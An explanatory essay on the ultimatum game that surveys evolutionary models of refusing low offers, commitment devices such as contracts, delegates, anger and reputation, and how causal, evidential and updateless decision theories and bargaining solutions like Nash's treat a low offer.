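Refusing once and then giving in does badly in the model of repeated play in *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty, 2026). In the simulations, the proposer offers either half the sum or 5% of it, and the responder demands one of the same two amounts. A tough responder always demands half. A compliant one demands half in the first round and then copies the proposer's previous offer, so after one low offer she demands only 5%. Proposers can be compliant too, starting with half and then offering whatever the responder last demanded.

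A proposer who always offers 5% gets nothing from a compliant responder in the first round but keeps 95% in every later round. A compliant proposer keeps 50% in every round. Always offering 5% therefore earns more when *δ* × 95% is greater than 50%, meaning *δ* is above about 53% and the game lasts a little over two rounds or more on average. In shorter games, compliant proposers can resist an invasion by players who always offer and accept 5%, whether they are paired with compliant or tough responders. In longer games, they can resist it only when paired with tough responders.

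Mandal and colleagues also find that fairness becomes less common as games get longer, at least when earnings strongly affect which strategies spread. Cooperation usually follows the opposite pattern and benefits from longer relationships. Much of the effect on fairness comes from compliant responders, who give in if a proposer holds out long enough, so the finding is not a reason for a responder to avoid long relationships.

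Even tough responders don't always win, because the pairing that resists players who always offer and accept 5% can still be invaded by stubborn proposers and compliant responders. Both sides also move at once in the model, so the responder commits to a demand before she sees the offer. Mandal and colleagues cite an experiment that is broadly consistent with the model's results. People bargained repeatedly with the same partner, and tough responders turned down many fair offers to build a reputation.

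### When refusing survives because it is cheap

Refusing can also persist when nobody has a reputation. *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) models large populations of proposers and responders who divide 40 units. Each responder has a minimum acceptable offer and refuses anything lower. More profitable strategies spread, but a small fraction of players misread the game and choose at random.

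Suppose nearly every proposer offers nine units. A responder who would refuse five earns almost as much as one who would accept it, because offers of five are rare. The pressure against refusing is therefore weak, and random mistakes keep enough refusers in the population to make low offers unprofitable.

The outcome depends on which side makes more mistakes. When 10% of responders and 1% of proposers choose at random, offers settle at nine units, a little over a fifth of the total. When the percentages are reversed, offers fall to two, because proposers keep making low offers by mistake and refusing each one costs the responder money. Gale and colleagues think responders are likely to make more mistakes because they have less at stake when offers are low. When they made the error rate depend on the stakes and started from an even spread of strategies, offers settled at nine units in every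 setting they reported.

They warn against relying much on the figure of about 20%, since other assumptions about mistakes give different figures. In a simpler game with only two possible offers, high offers survive small amounts of noise only if responders are nearly six times as noisy as proposers. *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* cautions that such two-offer games are of limited use unless one works out how they relate to the full game.

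### Getting ahead of a rival

A refusal usually costs the proposer more than it costs the responder, so it can improve the responder's position relative to the proposer's. In Huck and Oechssler's 1999 model, tastes evolve instead of strategies. People choose whatever suits their tastes, and the tastes of those who earn more money spread. Nowak and colleagues report the resulting rule that, in a group of *N* people, a responder should refuse only offers below 1/*N* of the sum.

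If a responder accepts a share *y*, the proposer gets 1 − *y*, which raises the average earnings of the other *N* − 1 people by (1 − *y*) / (*N* − 1). The responder falls behind that average when *y* is smaller than this amount, which simplifies to *y* < 1/*N*, so the rule is to refuse any share below 1/*N*. With two people, she should refuse anything under half. The threshold falls to 10% in a group of ten and 1% in a group of 100, so the argument explains very little about large populations.

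Rand, Tarnita and colleagues, in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (2013), find that refusals can evolve in a larger population when chance plays a bigger role. In their simulations, each of 100 players plays all the others in both roles, with no reputations. Players tend to copy high earners, but sometimes they copy low earners or adopt a random new strategy. If earnings almost entirely determine whom people copy, offers and thresholds collapse. With more randomness, average offers can settle between 30% and 50% and average thresholds between 20% and 35%, which is typical of experiments.

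Refusing can help a player finish ahead of a rival. For example, one player might offer 40% of 100 points and refuse anything less, while his rival offers 30% and would accept the same. The rival accepts the first player's offer, so the first player gets 60 points and the rival gets 40. The first player then refuses the rival's offer, and neither gets anything more. If he had accepted it, he would have finished with 90 points and his rival with 110. By refusing, he gave up 30 points but finished 20 ahead instead of 20 behind.

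When new strategies are rare, only two compete at a time, and a strategy succeeds by earning more than its rival. Rand and colleagues calculate that if earnings only weakly affect which strategies are copied, the most successful strategy in this case is to offer a third of the money and refuse anything less. When many strategies are present at once, the most successful is to offer half and accept everything, because beating one opponent matters little and each refusal loses income.

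They also ran an online experiment with 140 people and 40 cents at stake. As their theory predicted, participants who found it harder to tell which people around them were successful made higher demands. This evidence is modest because it is a correlation with a single survey question.

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2023), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, argue that a bias in the random changes produces the results of both Gale and colleagues and Rand and colleagues. A new threshold picked at random from the whole range averages half the sum, so it will usually be higher than a threshold already near zero. Akdeniz and van Veelen reduce this bias by having new strategies differ only slightly from old ones. Rand and colleagues had also tried small changes and reported results similar to their original ones, so the two groups disagree about how much the bias matters. This makes it unwise to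 rely on either model for a particular threshold.

### Does evolutionary success make refusing rational?

Some of these models give an individual no reason to refuse, because a habit can spread through a population without being good for the people who have it. In the model of Gale and colleagues, a responder who accepts everything always earns at least as much as one who refuses low offers. Refusing survives there because responders lose so little by it.

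The models of relative earnings don't help much either. A responder who wants money gains nothing from her rival's loss, and the refusers in Rand and colleagues' work would have had more money if they had accepted. The exception is a contest in which relative position decides who survives. If a town can support only one of its two shops, an owner might sensibly turn down a deal that would enrich her rival far more than herself.

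The reputation model is different because the refuser herself gets better offers later. Her reason to refuse is the extra money, which she could work out without knowing anything about evolution. The model adds evidence that the mechanism can work when many people use it, but she still has to estimate *v* and *δ* for her own situation. The estimate supports having the policy, but it is still disputed whether a responder who wants only money should carry it out once a low offer has arrived.

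Gale and colleagues, like Aumann, attribute the anger behind refusals to habits that benefit people in everyday bargaining. If they are right, a responder's anger at a low offer is poor evidence that refusing that particular offer will benefit the responder.

### When refusing only loses money

No policy can get a responder more than the proposer is able to give. If a company can afford a raise of only 2%, a worker who turns it down in the hope of 5% will get nothing. Many people seem to recognize this, since responders in Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment refused less often when the proposer had no fairer option. But every proposer has a reason to claim he can't do better. A responder who makes exceptions for proposers who can't offer more should rely on evidence she can check, such as the company's accounts, or proposers will learn to make that claim falsely.

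Refusing is also a pure loss if the proposer didn't know the policy when he made his offer and will never meet the responder again, and nobody else will hear what happened. The private refusals in the impunity game were like this. But if the responder refuses low offers only in public and accepts them in secret, proposers who come to expect this will make their low offers in secret. For example, if a company sues publicly but settles confidentially for very little, everyone may ask it for a confidential settlement.

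Finally, the proposer's offer may not depend on the responder's policy. A shop with fixed prices won't lower them because one customer walks out, and a buyer whose employer has set a maximum price can't go above it. Refusing may still be sensible if there is a better deal elsewhere, but the benefit then comes from that deal.

Among anonymous strangers, offers rise only if many responders would refuse low ones. In the $10 game with offers of $1 and $5, a proposer who cares only about money does better by offering $5 once more than 44% of responders would refuse $1. If 30% would refuse, proposers offer $1 and each responder who refuses loses $1. If 60% would refuse, everyone gets $5, including the people who would have accepted $1. In either case, a single responder gains nothing by joining the refusers, but a union that can get half the workforce to refuse may raise the offer for everybody.

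## Making sure a costly refusal is believed and carried out

Even if a responder has worked out that a policy of refusing low offers would earn her more, she still has to convince the proposer that she will follow it when refusing costs her money.

A responder can try to arrange beforehand for refusing to be the better choice when the offer comes. Contracts, delegates, anger and reputation mostly work this way. If she can't arrange this, she has to be someone who refuses even though accepting would pay more. Philosophers and decision theorists have argued since the 1980s about whether such a person is rational.

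### Binding oneself in advance

A commitment is anything that binds an agent to a later action it might not otherwise choose. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gives the example of a house that is worth $20,000 to a buyer, as the seller knows. The buyer wants to pay only $16,000, but if he merely says so, the seller can hold out for more, since he would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any higher price, the house would now cost him over $21,000 in total. He can show the seller the bet, so she can see that he would do better to walk away than to pay more than $16,000.

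A responder in the $10 game could do the same by signing a contract to pay a friend $5 if she accepts less than $5. Accepting $1 would then leave her $4 poorer, so she would do better to refuse. This makes her threat to refuse credible even to a proposer who thinks she cares only about money.

The responder is weak in the ordinary game because she moves last. Schelling borrows the term "last clear chance" from accident law for the final point at which someone could still have prevented the damage. Without a contract, the responder has the last clear chance to save the deal, and the proposer can count on her to take it. A contract lets her give up that chance, so the proposer must offer enough to avoid a breakdown.

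Such contracts are weak because the other bargainer can pay the third party to waive them. The third party in the house sale will collect nothing if the sale goes through at $16,000, so the seller can offer a small sum for releasing the buyer from the bet. In the $10 game, a proposer could offer $3 and give the responder's friend 50 cents to waive the $5. The friend gains nothing from a refusal, so she has good reason to agree. Schelling suggests making bets with many people, so that bringing them all into the negotiation costs too much. He also imagines firms that specialize in holding such contracts and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

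Negotiators often bind themselves without a contract. Union officials may tell their members that the company can easily pay $2 an hour and that only an incompetent negotiator would settle for less. If the company then offers $1.60, the officials can't accept it without risking their jobs. A government can point to a law that limits what its negotiators may concede, if the legislature won't meet again in time to change it. Tying the demand to a principle also helps. Schelling doubts that anyone could commit firmly to exactly $2.07½, because $2.02¼ would do nearly as well. But a commitment to profit sharing might produce the $2.07½ figure and be much easier to defend.

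The other side can also undermine these commitments. A company might offer fringe benefits that are hard to convert into a wage, which lets the officials accept less while claiming to have kept their word. Officials who want to settle may even welcome the excuse. A commitment also can't influence the offer unless the proposer learns of it before he commits himself to one. If he learns too late, the responder is still bound to refuse a low offer and lose money.

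### Do people use commitments when they can?

In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) tested visible commitments with students in Jena, Germany, 96 in each version of the game. Students played 16 rounds, each with a new partner, and each pair had €12 to divide. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In the ordinary version, the responder chose a minimum acceptable offer that the proposer couldn't see. In another version, the proposer saw the minimum before making an offer, and the responder could not later accept less.

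No responder with a visible commitment demanded €10, the amount they should demand if both players care only about money, since it leaves the proposer the €2 he would get anyway. Most asked for about half, although some proposers in the ordinary game tried to keep €10 or more. Chlaß and Miettinen think the best explanations are reciprocity and a wish to give both sides similar opportunities. Responders may also have feared that a proposer left with only €2 would sink the deal out of spite, since that would cost him nothing. Schelling makes a similar exception for a seller angry enough to withhold the house.

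Even with these moderate commitments, responders were earning an estimated €5.90 by the last round, compared with €3.60 in the ordinary game. Proposers earned about the same in both, roughly €5.70 and €5.90, so most of the responders' gain came from deals that would otherwise have failed. By the end, agreement was about 21 percentage points more likely. Responders with hidden minimums gradually lowered them, as one would expect, since a hidden minimum can't raise an offer.

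People seem more reluctant to commit themselves when they can choose how binding the commitment is. In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, responders announced a minimum acceptable offer and chose a penalty to pay if they accepted less. Fewer than 40% chose a penalty large enough to make the commitment fully credible, although proposers were more likely to give in and offer more when responders did so.

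The penalty matters more than the announced minimum. Suppose a responder announces a minimum of $5, with a $2 penalty if she accepts less. Accepting $3 would still leave her with $1, so a proposer who cares only about money can ignore the $5 and offer slightly more than $2. To make the $5 minimum credible, she needs a penalty of about $5. Many people preferred a smaller penalty, perhaps because they could still gain by accepting some low offers if the proposer didn't give in, but the proposer can see that too.

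### Sending a delegate

A delegate can make a refusal credible if she carries instructions that nobody can change in time, or if she has different incentives from the person who sent her. Schelling gives the example of car insurance. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a driver can, because it plainly has to carry out its threats to protect its reputation in later cases.

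Whether the delegate refuses a low offer therefore depends on how she is paid. If a responder in the $10 game lets her delegate keep a fifth of any money she accepts, the delegate earns 20 cents by accepting $1 and nothing by refusing, so she accepts. If the responder instead pays her $1 for either refusing a low offer or bringing home at least $5, and nothing for accepting less, she will refuse $1. But once the $1 offer has arrived, both of them would like to change the contract. If the responder pays the delegate $1.50 to accept, the delegate earns 50 cents more than by refusing, and the responder loses 50 cents instead of $1. To believe that the delegate will refuse, the proposer needs to know that they can't change the contract.

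Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic delegation*, studied delegates in an ultimatum game experiment. The delegates' pay did not come out of the money being divided. When the responder used a delegate whose arrangements the proposer couldn't observe, her share fell. Proposers expected the delegate to be more willing than the responder to accept a low offer. According to Chlaß and Miettinen, delegates whose incentives the other side could see helped whoever sent them, including responders. A responder who hires a tough delegate in secret may therefore be worse off than if she had bargained herself.

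Fershtman and Gneezy also found that proposers did better with delegates, whether or not they had a choice about using one. Commitment can't explain this, because a proposer's offer is already take-it-or-leave-it, so sending someone else doesn't bind him any further. Sutan and Vranceanu, in *Lying about Delegation*, suggest that responders could no longer blame the proposer for the unfair division, or didn't want to punish the delegate.

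If delegates make responders less willing to refuse, a proposer might pretend to have one. Sutan and Vranceanu tested this with 255 participants at a business school in Dijon. The proposer had 200 units to divide, and the responder was offered either 80 or 30. The proposer could hand the decision to a delegate, or offer 30 himself and claim that the delegate had chosen it, which the responder could not check. If the responder accepted, the lie left the proposer with 160 units, versus 120 if he honestly offered 80.

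Many proposers falsely blamed a delegate for a low offer, and responders accepted the offer more readily when proposers could do this. They accepted it most often when delegates could refuse to take the blame, perhaps because the claim then seemed more believable. About 20% of delegates did refuse. A responder who wants to maintain a policy of refusing low offers should probably treat a delegate's offer like any other, unless she can verify that the person behind it had no control over it. Otherwise, proposers can easily get around her policy.

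Limits on a human delegate may also achieve less than hoped. *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* describes an experiment in which proposers set upper or lower bounds on the offer an intermediary could make. The bounds ruled out some offers but otherwise influenced intermediaries about as much as a non-binding suggestion did. The experiment concerned offers, but a responder's delegate who is told to refuse anything under $3 may likewise not hold out for $5.

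### Anger as a commitment

Someone who would enjoy refusing an insulting offer more than having the money needs no contract to hold them to it. Schelling says a negotiator might pretend to want revenge badly enough to accept harm to himself, but that this works best for people who really are vengeful. In his example, a man at the door who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot.

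The economist Robert Frank built a general theory around this idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). He argued that people who reliably get angry at unfair treatment can benefit from it, because others expect them to retaliate even at a loss and so avoid treating them badly. This works only if others can recognize the disposition and it is hard to fake. Frank thought that people's faces, voices and reputations reveal the disposition well enough, although not perfectly.

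It is debatable whether someone can produce the right signs on purpose. DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* discusses a job candidate whose confidence or shyness shows during an interview. If he firmly resolves beforehand to be bold, his demeanor changes, which changes how the interviewer reacts. A responder could similarly settle on a minimum before she meets the proposer and look more determined as a result. A reader of the post objected that trying to look like someone who won't give in is not quite the same as being someone who won't. The objection is fair, and a proposer with some experience may be able to tell the difference.

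Anger has drawbacks as a commitment to refuse. It fades. In one experiment, people accepted more unfair offers after waiting ten minutes, so a patient proposer can ask for an answer the next day. Anger also leads people to refuse when refusing can't influence anyone, as in Yamagishi's private impunity game. And proposers misjudge it, as the Milan students did. If a proposer doesn't foresee the anger, it can't raise his offer, and both sides lose the money when the responder refuses.

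### Reputation and the chain-store game

A responder can also put her reputation at stake. A union that bargains with many companies can point out that if it gives in to one, the others will expect the same. A company with one plant and one union cannot make this argument. Schelling adds that for this to work, both the original demand and the final settlement must become public, so the company may try to keep the talks secret.

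Reputation has the same problem as repeated bargaining when everyone knows which round is the last. Reinhard Selten made this problem famous in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978). In his example, a chain has branches in 20 towns, and in one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, the chain earns 5 in that town. If the rival enters, the chain can either share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which leaves both with nothing.

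In the last town the chain will share the market, because there are no later rivals to deter. The rival in the nineteenth town can work this out, so he enters too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. The chain earns 2 in each town, or 40 in all. Yet if it fought the first five rivals and this kept the other 15 out, it would earn 75. Selten accepted the logic of backward induction but said he would fight in the chain's position.

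In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that fighting can make sense if the rivals are slightly unsure what kind of chain they face. Their reasoning also applies to refusals. Suppose a responder plays several rounds of the $10 game, each against a different proposer. Each proposer sees the earlier rounds and can offer $5 or $1. With probability *p* the responder is stubborn and always refuses $1. Otherwise she cares only about money. The proposers can't tell which type she is.

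In the last round, a responder who cares only about money accepts $1. A proposer who offers $1 earns $9 × (1 − *p*) on average, where *p* is the probability that the responder rejects the offer. Offering $5 earns him at least as much if *p* is at least 4/9, or about 44%.

In the round before, a money-minded responder has some reason to refuse $1, because refusing makes her look stubborn. But if such responders always refused, a refusal would tell the next proposer nothing. When *p* is below 4/9, the equilibrium has her refuse just often enough that the next proposer, having seen a refusal, thinks the chance that she is stubborn is exactly 4/9. This requires the total probability of a refusal, from both kinds of responder, to be *p* ÷ (4/9). The current proposer offers $5 if that probability is at least 4/9, which means that

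*p* ≥ (4/9)², or about 20%.

Each additional round multiplies the threshold by another 4/9. With five rounds left, a proposer offers $5 if he thinks there is a 2% chance that the responder is stubborn. With ten rounds left, the threshold is about 0.03%. A responder who cares only about money can therefore get good offers for most of a long series by acting stubborn, although her advantage disappears near the end.

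This depends on proposers seeing earlier refusals and believing that a few responders really are stubborn. The experiments suggest that this belief would usually be correct. But the argument doesn't support refusing in a single anonymous game, or in the last round of a series, unless the responder actually is stubborn.

### Letting the proposer read the code

A responder that is a computer program can show its code to the proposer, which is a kind of proof that people can't offer. If the program accepts $5 or more and refuses anything less, a proposer who reads the code knows exactly what it will do, provided he is sure that this code will run and that nobody can replace it once he has made his offer.

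Programs can also make commitments that depend on each other's code. DiGiovanni cites a well-known example by McAfee for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. McAfee's program cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two copies therefore cooperate, and neither player can gain by switching to a program that defects, because the other player's program would then defect too. The rule is brittle because the program would also defect against one that behaves identically but is written differently. More flexible versions look for a proof that the other program will cooperate.

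A responder's program could use the same idea to make an exception that is hard to exploit. For example, it might accept $2 only from a proposer whose code shows that he could not have offered more. A human responder hearing the same excuse would have to rely on documents or trust.

Being able to read a player's code doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction of what it will do. Gibbard (1992) illustrates this in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* with ampeh, a game that girls play in Ghana. Two players clap and then jump onto one foot. One tries to land on the same foot as the other, who tries to avoid a match. Suppose the players are two robots that can read each other's programs. They can't both predict each other in time, because then the first would always match and the second would always avoid a match, which is impossible. At least one of them must lack the computing power to work out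 what the other will do. A responder that wants proposers to predict its refusals should therefore keep its rule simple.

### What three decision theories do with a $1 offer

Suppose the responder has no contract, delegate or future reputation, and cares only about money, not fairness. She has just received an offer of $1. Whether she refuses depends on her decision theory, the rule she uses to compare her options.

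A causal agent takes the dollar, since refusing would bring her nothing. An evidential agent chooses the act that would be the best news about how much she will get. Before she saw the offer, learning that she refuses low offers might have been good news, since it would suggest that the proposer had foreseen this and offered more. But as Yudkowsky's wiki entry *Ultimatum game* explains, once she has seen the offer, refusing gives her no new evidence about it, so she accepts too.

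An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before she knew the offer. If the proposer could predict her well enough, that policy was to refuse low offers, so she refuses the $1.

The table shows how timing changes the answers. It assumes that the proposer predicts the responder accurately, cares only about money, and chooses between $5 and $1.

| When the responder settles her answer to a $1 offer | Causal | Evidential | Updateless |
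|---|---|---|---|
| Before the proposer examines her, with a way to bind herself | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| After he has sealed his offer in an envelope, but before she opens it | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| After she has seen an offer of $1 | Accept | Accept | Refuse |

The envelope case resembles Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. A player can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. Causal agents take both boxes because the contents are already fixed. Evidential agents take only the closed box because doing so is a sign that the million is there. Similarly, a causal responder thinks that her answer can't change what is in the envelope, while an evidential responder takes her willingness to refuse as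 a sign that it contains $5.

### How an updateless responder could get $9

An updateless responder may be able to get far more than half if the proposer can predict her perfectly. Yudkowsky considers a causal or evidential proposer who can offer any whole-dollar share of $10 and simulates the responder's reaction to each offer. The proposer finds that she would refuse anything below $9. He offers $9 because that leaves him with $1, while any lower offer would leave him with nothing.

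The responder arrives at this policy by reasoning about the proposer. A responder that works by proving theorems would first look for a policy that guarantees it $10. It presumably finds none, since a proposer who would keep nothing has no reason to prefer a deal to a refusal. It then looks for a policy that guarantees $9, and finds that refusing any lower offer guarantees that amount.

The roles can also be reversed. If an updateless proposer faces a causal responder, he can prove that she will accept $1, so he offers that and keeps $9. In both cases, the causal player treats the other's behavior as fixed and makes the best of it, and the updateless player takes advantage of this. Two updateless players can't both win this way. Whether demanding $9 is extortion is a separate question.

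An updateless responder doesn't refuse every low offer. If she faces anonymous strangers who can't learn anything about her, the policy that looked best beforehand may well have been to accept $1, in which case she accepts it. Yudkowsky concedes that people in experiments could be criticized for acting as if they could read each other's code. He replies that they may have a good sense of the kinds of people they are likely to meet, or that evolution may have given them a habit that works among agents who reason about each other.

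### Carrying out a threat that has failed

A responder may have had excellent reasons to adopt a policy of rejecting low offers and still wonder, when offered $1, why she should follow it. The philosopher David Gauthier gave one of the best-known arguments for following through. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he contrasts people who always do whatever benefits them most with "constrained maximizers", who keep mutually beneficial agreements when they expect others to do so too. He argues that constrained maximizers do better because other people can often recognize them and prefer to cooperate with them. It is therefore rational to become a constrained maximizer, and Gauthier concludes that it is also rational to act as one, even when breaking an agreement would bring a greater benefit. He had argued similarly about nuclear deterrence in 1984, claiming that if it is rational to adopt a policy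 of retaliation, it is rational to retaliate.

Derek Parfit denied that acting on a disposition is rational just because it was rational to acquire it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he describes an armed robber who breaks into a man's house, demands the contents of his safe and threatens his children. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer influence him and the robber has nothing to gain by making them. Taking the drug is rational, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational. Parfit called this "rational irrationality". In the same way, a responder could have good reason to become someone who refuses $1, and still be irrational when she refuses it.

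Gauthier and Parfit could agree about what sort of person it is advantageous to be, but their disagreement matters to a responder who can change her mind. If Parfit convinces her, she will want to drop her policy of refusing low offers as soon as she is offered $1, and a proposer who knows this will offer $1. She therefore needs a drug, a contract or something else that takes the choice away from her. If Gauthier convinces her, she can simply carry out the policy, provided the proposer can tell that she will.

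Critics of Gauthier point out that almost any act might belong to a disposition that would have been worth acquiring in some situation. Suppose someone would have paid the responder $1,000 last week to become a person who refuses even splits, but she never met him. His hypothetical offer gives her no good reason to turn down $5 today. A defender of refusal therefore has to explain why she should follow the policy that looked best before this particular game rather than one that would have suited some other situation. Updateless agents face a version of this problem. A textbook game specifies the starting point from which to judge policies, but a real person has to decide how much of what she knows to set aside.

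Keeping an agreement also differs in an important way from carrying out a threat. Someone who keeps her side of a good bargain usually ends up better off than if she had never made it, whereas a responder who refuses $1 ends up worse off than if she had never had her policy. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier came to hold that it is rational to carry out a plan only if doing so leaves the agent better off than if she had never adopted it. Carrying out a threat that has already failed doesn't meet this condition, so his later view does little to justify refusing a $1 offer.

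An updateless agent would reply that this is the wrong comparison. If the policy brings in enough good offers from other proposers, she accepts the occasional lost dollar as part of their cost. The critic answers that the agent now knows she is in one of the bad cases, where refusing gains her nothing. They disagree about whether that knowledge should change her decision, and calculating the policy's average earnings can't settle the disagreement.

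Gibbard, criticizing the philosopher Edward McClennen's account of game theory, identifies a mistake that a responder might make in defending herself. She might think, "If I refuse low offers, he will have expected that, so he will have offered more." Gibbard separates two meanings of such a sentence. Suppose someone good at arithmetic has won prizes of $58 and $67 and can collect them only by stating the correct total. If he is going to conclude that the total is $130, then it probably is $130. But this gives him no reason to state $130, because if he did, he would be wrong and get nothing.

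Likewise, a responder may be confident that the proposer has predicted her choice correctly, even if he would have made the same offer had she chosen differently. Gibbard's example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If each reasons as though the other would see their choice and respond to it, both drive straight and crash.

This objection is strong if the proposer merely guessed what people like the responder would do, but weaker if he ran a copy of her decision procedure. Supporters of logical decision theories, such as updateless decision theory, would say that if her procedure had given a different answer, so would the copy, and the offer would have been different. Causal decision theorists reply that the copy has already run and nothing she does now can affect it.

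### Whether causal agents lose out

Supporters of updateless reasoning often argue that agents who refuse low offers get $5 or even $9, while those who accept get $1, so refusers might become more common. DiGiovanni disputes this, although he is sympathetic to taking only one box in Newcomb's problem. A causal agent who expects to bargain can commit in advance to refusing low offers, because doing so causes proposers to offer more. She then gets the same $5 without giving up causal decision theory. If both kinds of agent earn the same, success in bargaining doesn't select for the updateless kind.

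The obvious reply is that an updateless agent needs no such foresight, because she can meet a kind of bargaining she never imagined and still act as she would have wanted to commit herself to acting. DiGiovanni answers with a dilemma about an agent called Bob. If Bob adopted a logical decision theory before the situation arose, he in effect committed himself in advance. If he adopts it only now, the fact that he and the other agent are both trying to follow the same theory isn't enough to explain why their choices are so closely linked that one determines the other.

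A reader objected that a causal agent could protect herself fully only by committing very broadly to act as she would have wished to commit herself, and that this amounts to adopting the rival theory. DiGiovanni replies that the commitment is worth making only where other agents can observe it and respond. He considers someone who learns he has lost a coin toss and must now decide whether to pay $100. Had he won, a predictor would have given him $10,000, but only if it expected him to pay after losing. An updateless agent pays, while a causal agent who never had a chance to commit beforehand keeps the $100. DiGiovanni sees no reason why keeping it should put the causal agent at a disadvantage in the long run.

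DiGiovanni seems right that good results in bargaining don't show that updateless agents will win out everywhere, but his reply leaves them one advantage. Suppose the proposer examined the responder yesterday, and she hears about the game only today. A contract signed today comes too late to influence his prediction. But if she was already updateless yesterday, he would have predicted that she would refuse, even if she had never thought about the ultimatum game. The size of this advantage depends on how often others can predict an agent before she has had time to prepare, and DiGiovanni thinks such situations are rarer than many people claim.

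Learning from experience doesn't clearly favor updateless agents either. DiGiovanni cites Bell and colleagues (2021) on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Under certain assumptions, one common type of learning program can settle only on policies that take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as a causal agent would.

Even a sincerely updateless responder has to convince the proposer that she will refuse a low offer. DiGiovanni doubts that this would be easy. Taking new information into account works well in almost every other decision, so she would have to overcome a strong habit just when following it would benefit her. She would also have to work out, after the fact, which policy had looked best beforehand. A proposer who can't inspect her reasoning may conclude that she will take the dollar, and in that case the responder would do well to sign the contract too.

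## Choosing the fair share to measure offers against

A responder who refuses unfair offers needs to decide what her fair share is. When two strangers divide $10 that neither earned, $5 seems the obvious answer. It is less obvious when they value money differently, when one has a better alternative, or when one can harm the other. Economists have several rules for such cases, which give different answers.

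### Three ways to divide the same $10

Suppose each extra dollar adds the same utility for the proposer, while the responder's utility is the square root of the money she gets. Utility here describes how someone chooses between gambles. The proposer would be equally happy with $5 for certain and a coin toss that pays $10 or nothing. The responder would be equally happy with $2.50 and the same coin toss, because the square root of 2.5 is half the square root of 10.

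Equal division ignores this difference and gives each of them $5, on the principle that neither has a better claim to the money. Anyone can check the result by counting the money.

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) started from conditions that an agreement between two rational people should meet. It should be on the Pareto frontier, give both the same if their positions are symmetrical, and not depend on the units used to measure either player's utility. If the two would choose some division from a list, they should also still choose it when other divisions are removed. Nash proved that the only rule that meets all these conditions is to pick the division that maximizes the product of the two players' gains in utility over the disagreement point.

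If the responder gets *y* dollars, the product of the two utilities is (10 − *y*) × √*y*. It is greatest when 10 − *y* = 2*y*, which gives her about $3.33. Starting from an even split, moving $1 from her to the proposer would raise his utility by 20% and lower hers by only about 11%, so the product would rise. At $3.33, a small transfer in either direction raises one utility by the same percentage as it lowers the other.

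This division may not be fair. The responder gets less because she is more afraid of ending up with nothing, and the person who needs the money more is often the one who is more afraid. Nash described the symmetry condition as equal bargaining skill, so his solution is at least as much a prediction of what skilled bargainers would agree to as a standard of justice.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced the condition about striking out options. They required instead that a player should not end up worse off when the options open to that player improve. Under the resulting rule, both players get the same fraction of the most they could have had without leaving the other below the disagreement point. Here, each could have had at most the whole $10, so

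(10 − *y*) / 10 = √*y* / √10.

The responder gets about $3.82, and both players reach about 62% of their maximum utility.

The two rules respond differently to a limit on what the proposer may keep. If he may keep no more than $7, Nash's rule still gives the responder $3.33, because that division is still allowed. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives her about $5.03, because the proposer's best possible outcome has dropped from $10 to $7. Nash's defense is that two people who would agree on a division with every option open should be willing to promise not to pursue the others. Critics reply that an extreme option gives a player leverage even if nobody expects to use it, so a player who loses one should expect a worse deal. Real responders seem to agree at least partly with the critics. In Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment, they judged the same $2 offer differently depending on what else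 the proposer could have chosen.

### Why "equal gain" has no meaning by itself

A simpler idea is to give both players the same gain in utility. Setting 10 − *y* equal to √*y* gives the responder about $7.30. But multiplying all her utilities by 10 would describe the same preferences, since she would still trade the coin toss for $2.50, so her choices can't show which scale is right. With the multiplied utilities, equal gains would give her about 84 cents.

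In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter a few belongings. Under Nash's solution, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. These figures don't show that Bill did better, because tripling all of Jack's utilities wouldn't change any choice he would make.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules avoid this problem by never comparing one player's units with the other's. Multiplying her utility by 10 multiplies Nash's product by 10 at every division, so the same division still has the largest product. It also leaves her fraction of her own maximum unchanged. But neither rule can take into account that the money may matter far more to one person than to the other.

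In real negotiations, people do argue about how much the money matters, and the argument can go either way. Nalebuff (2019), in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, recalls negotiating for a small company with a partner 2,000 times its size. The partner could buy ingredients more cheaply and save $5 million. It asked for $4 million of this, arguing that money mattered so little to it that it needed more to get the same benefit. Nalebuff's side replied that if money mattered so little, the partner could easily give up $4 million. The partner wanted equal gains and the small company wanted equal sacrifices, each measured from its own ideal outcome. (In the end the partner bought the company, and they split an even larger sum.)

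Experiments don't settle which argument is better. Nalebuff cites a 1974 study in which people dividing tokens of unequal value came closer to equal sacrifice, and a 1979 study in which eight of nine reported results were at or near equal gain.

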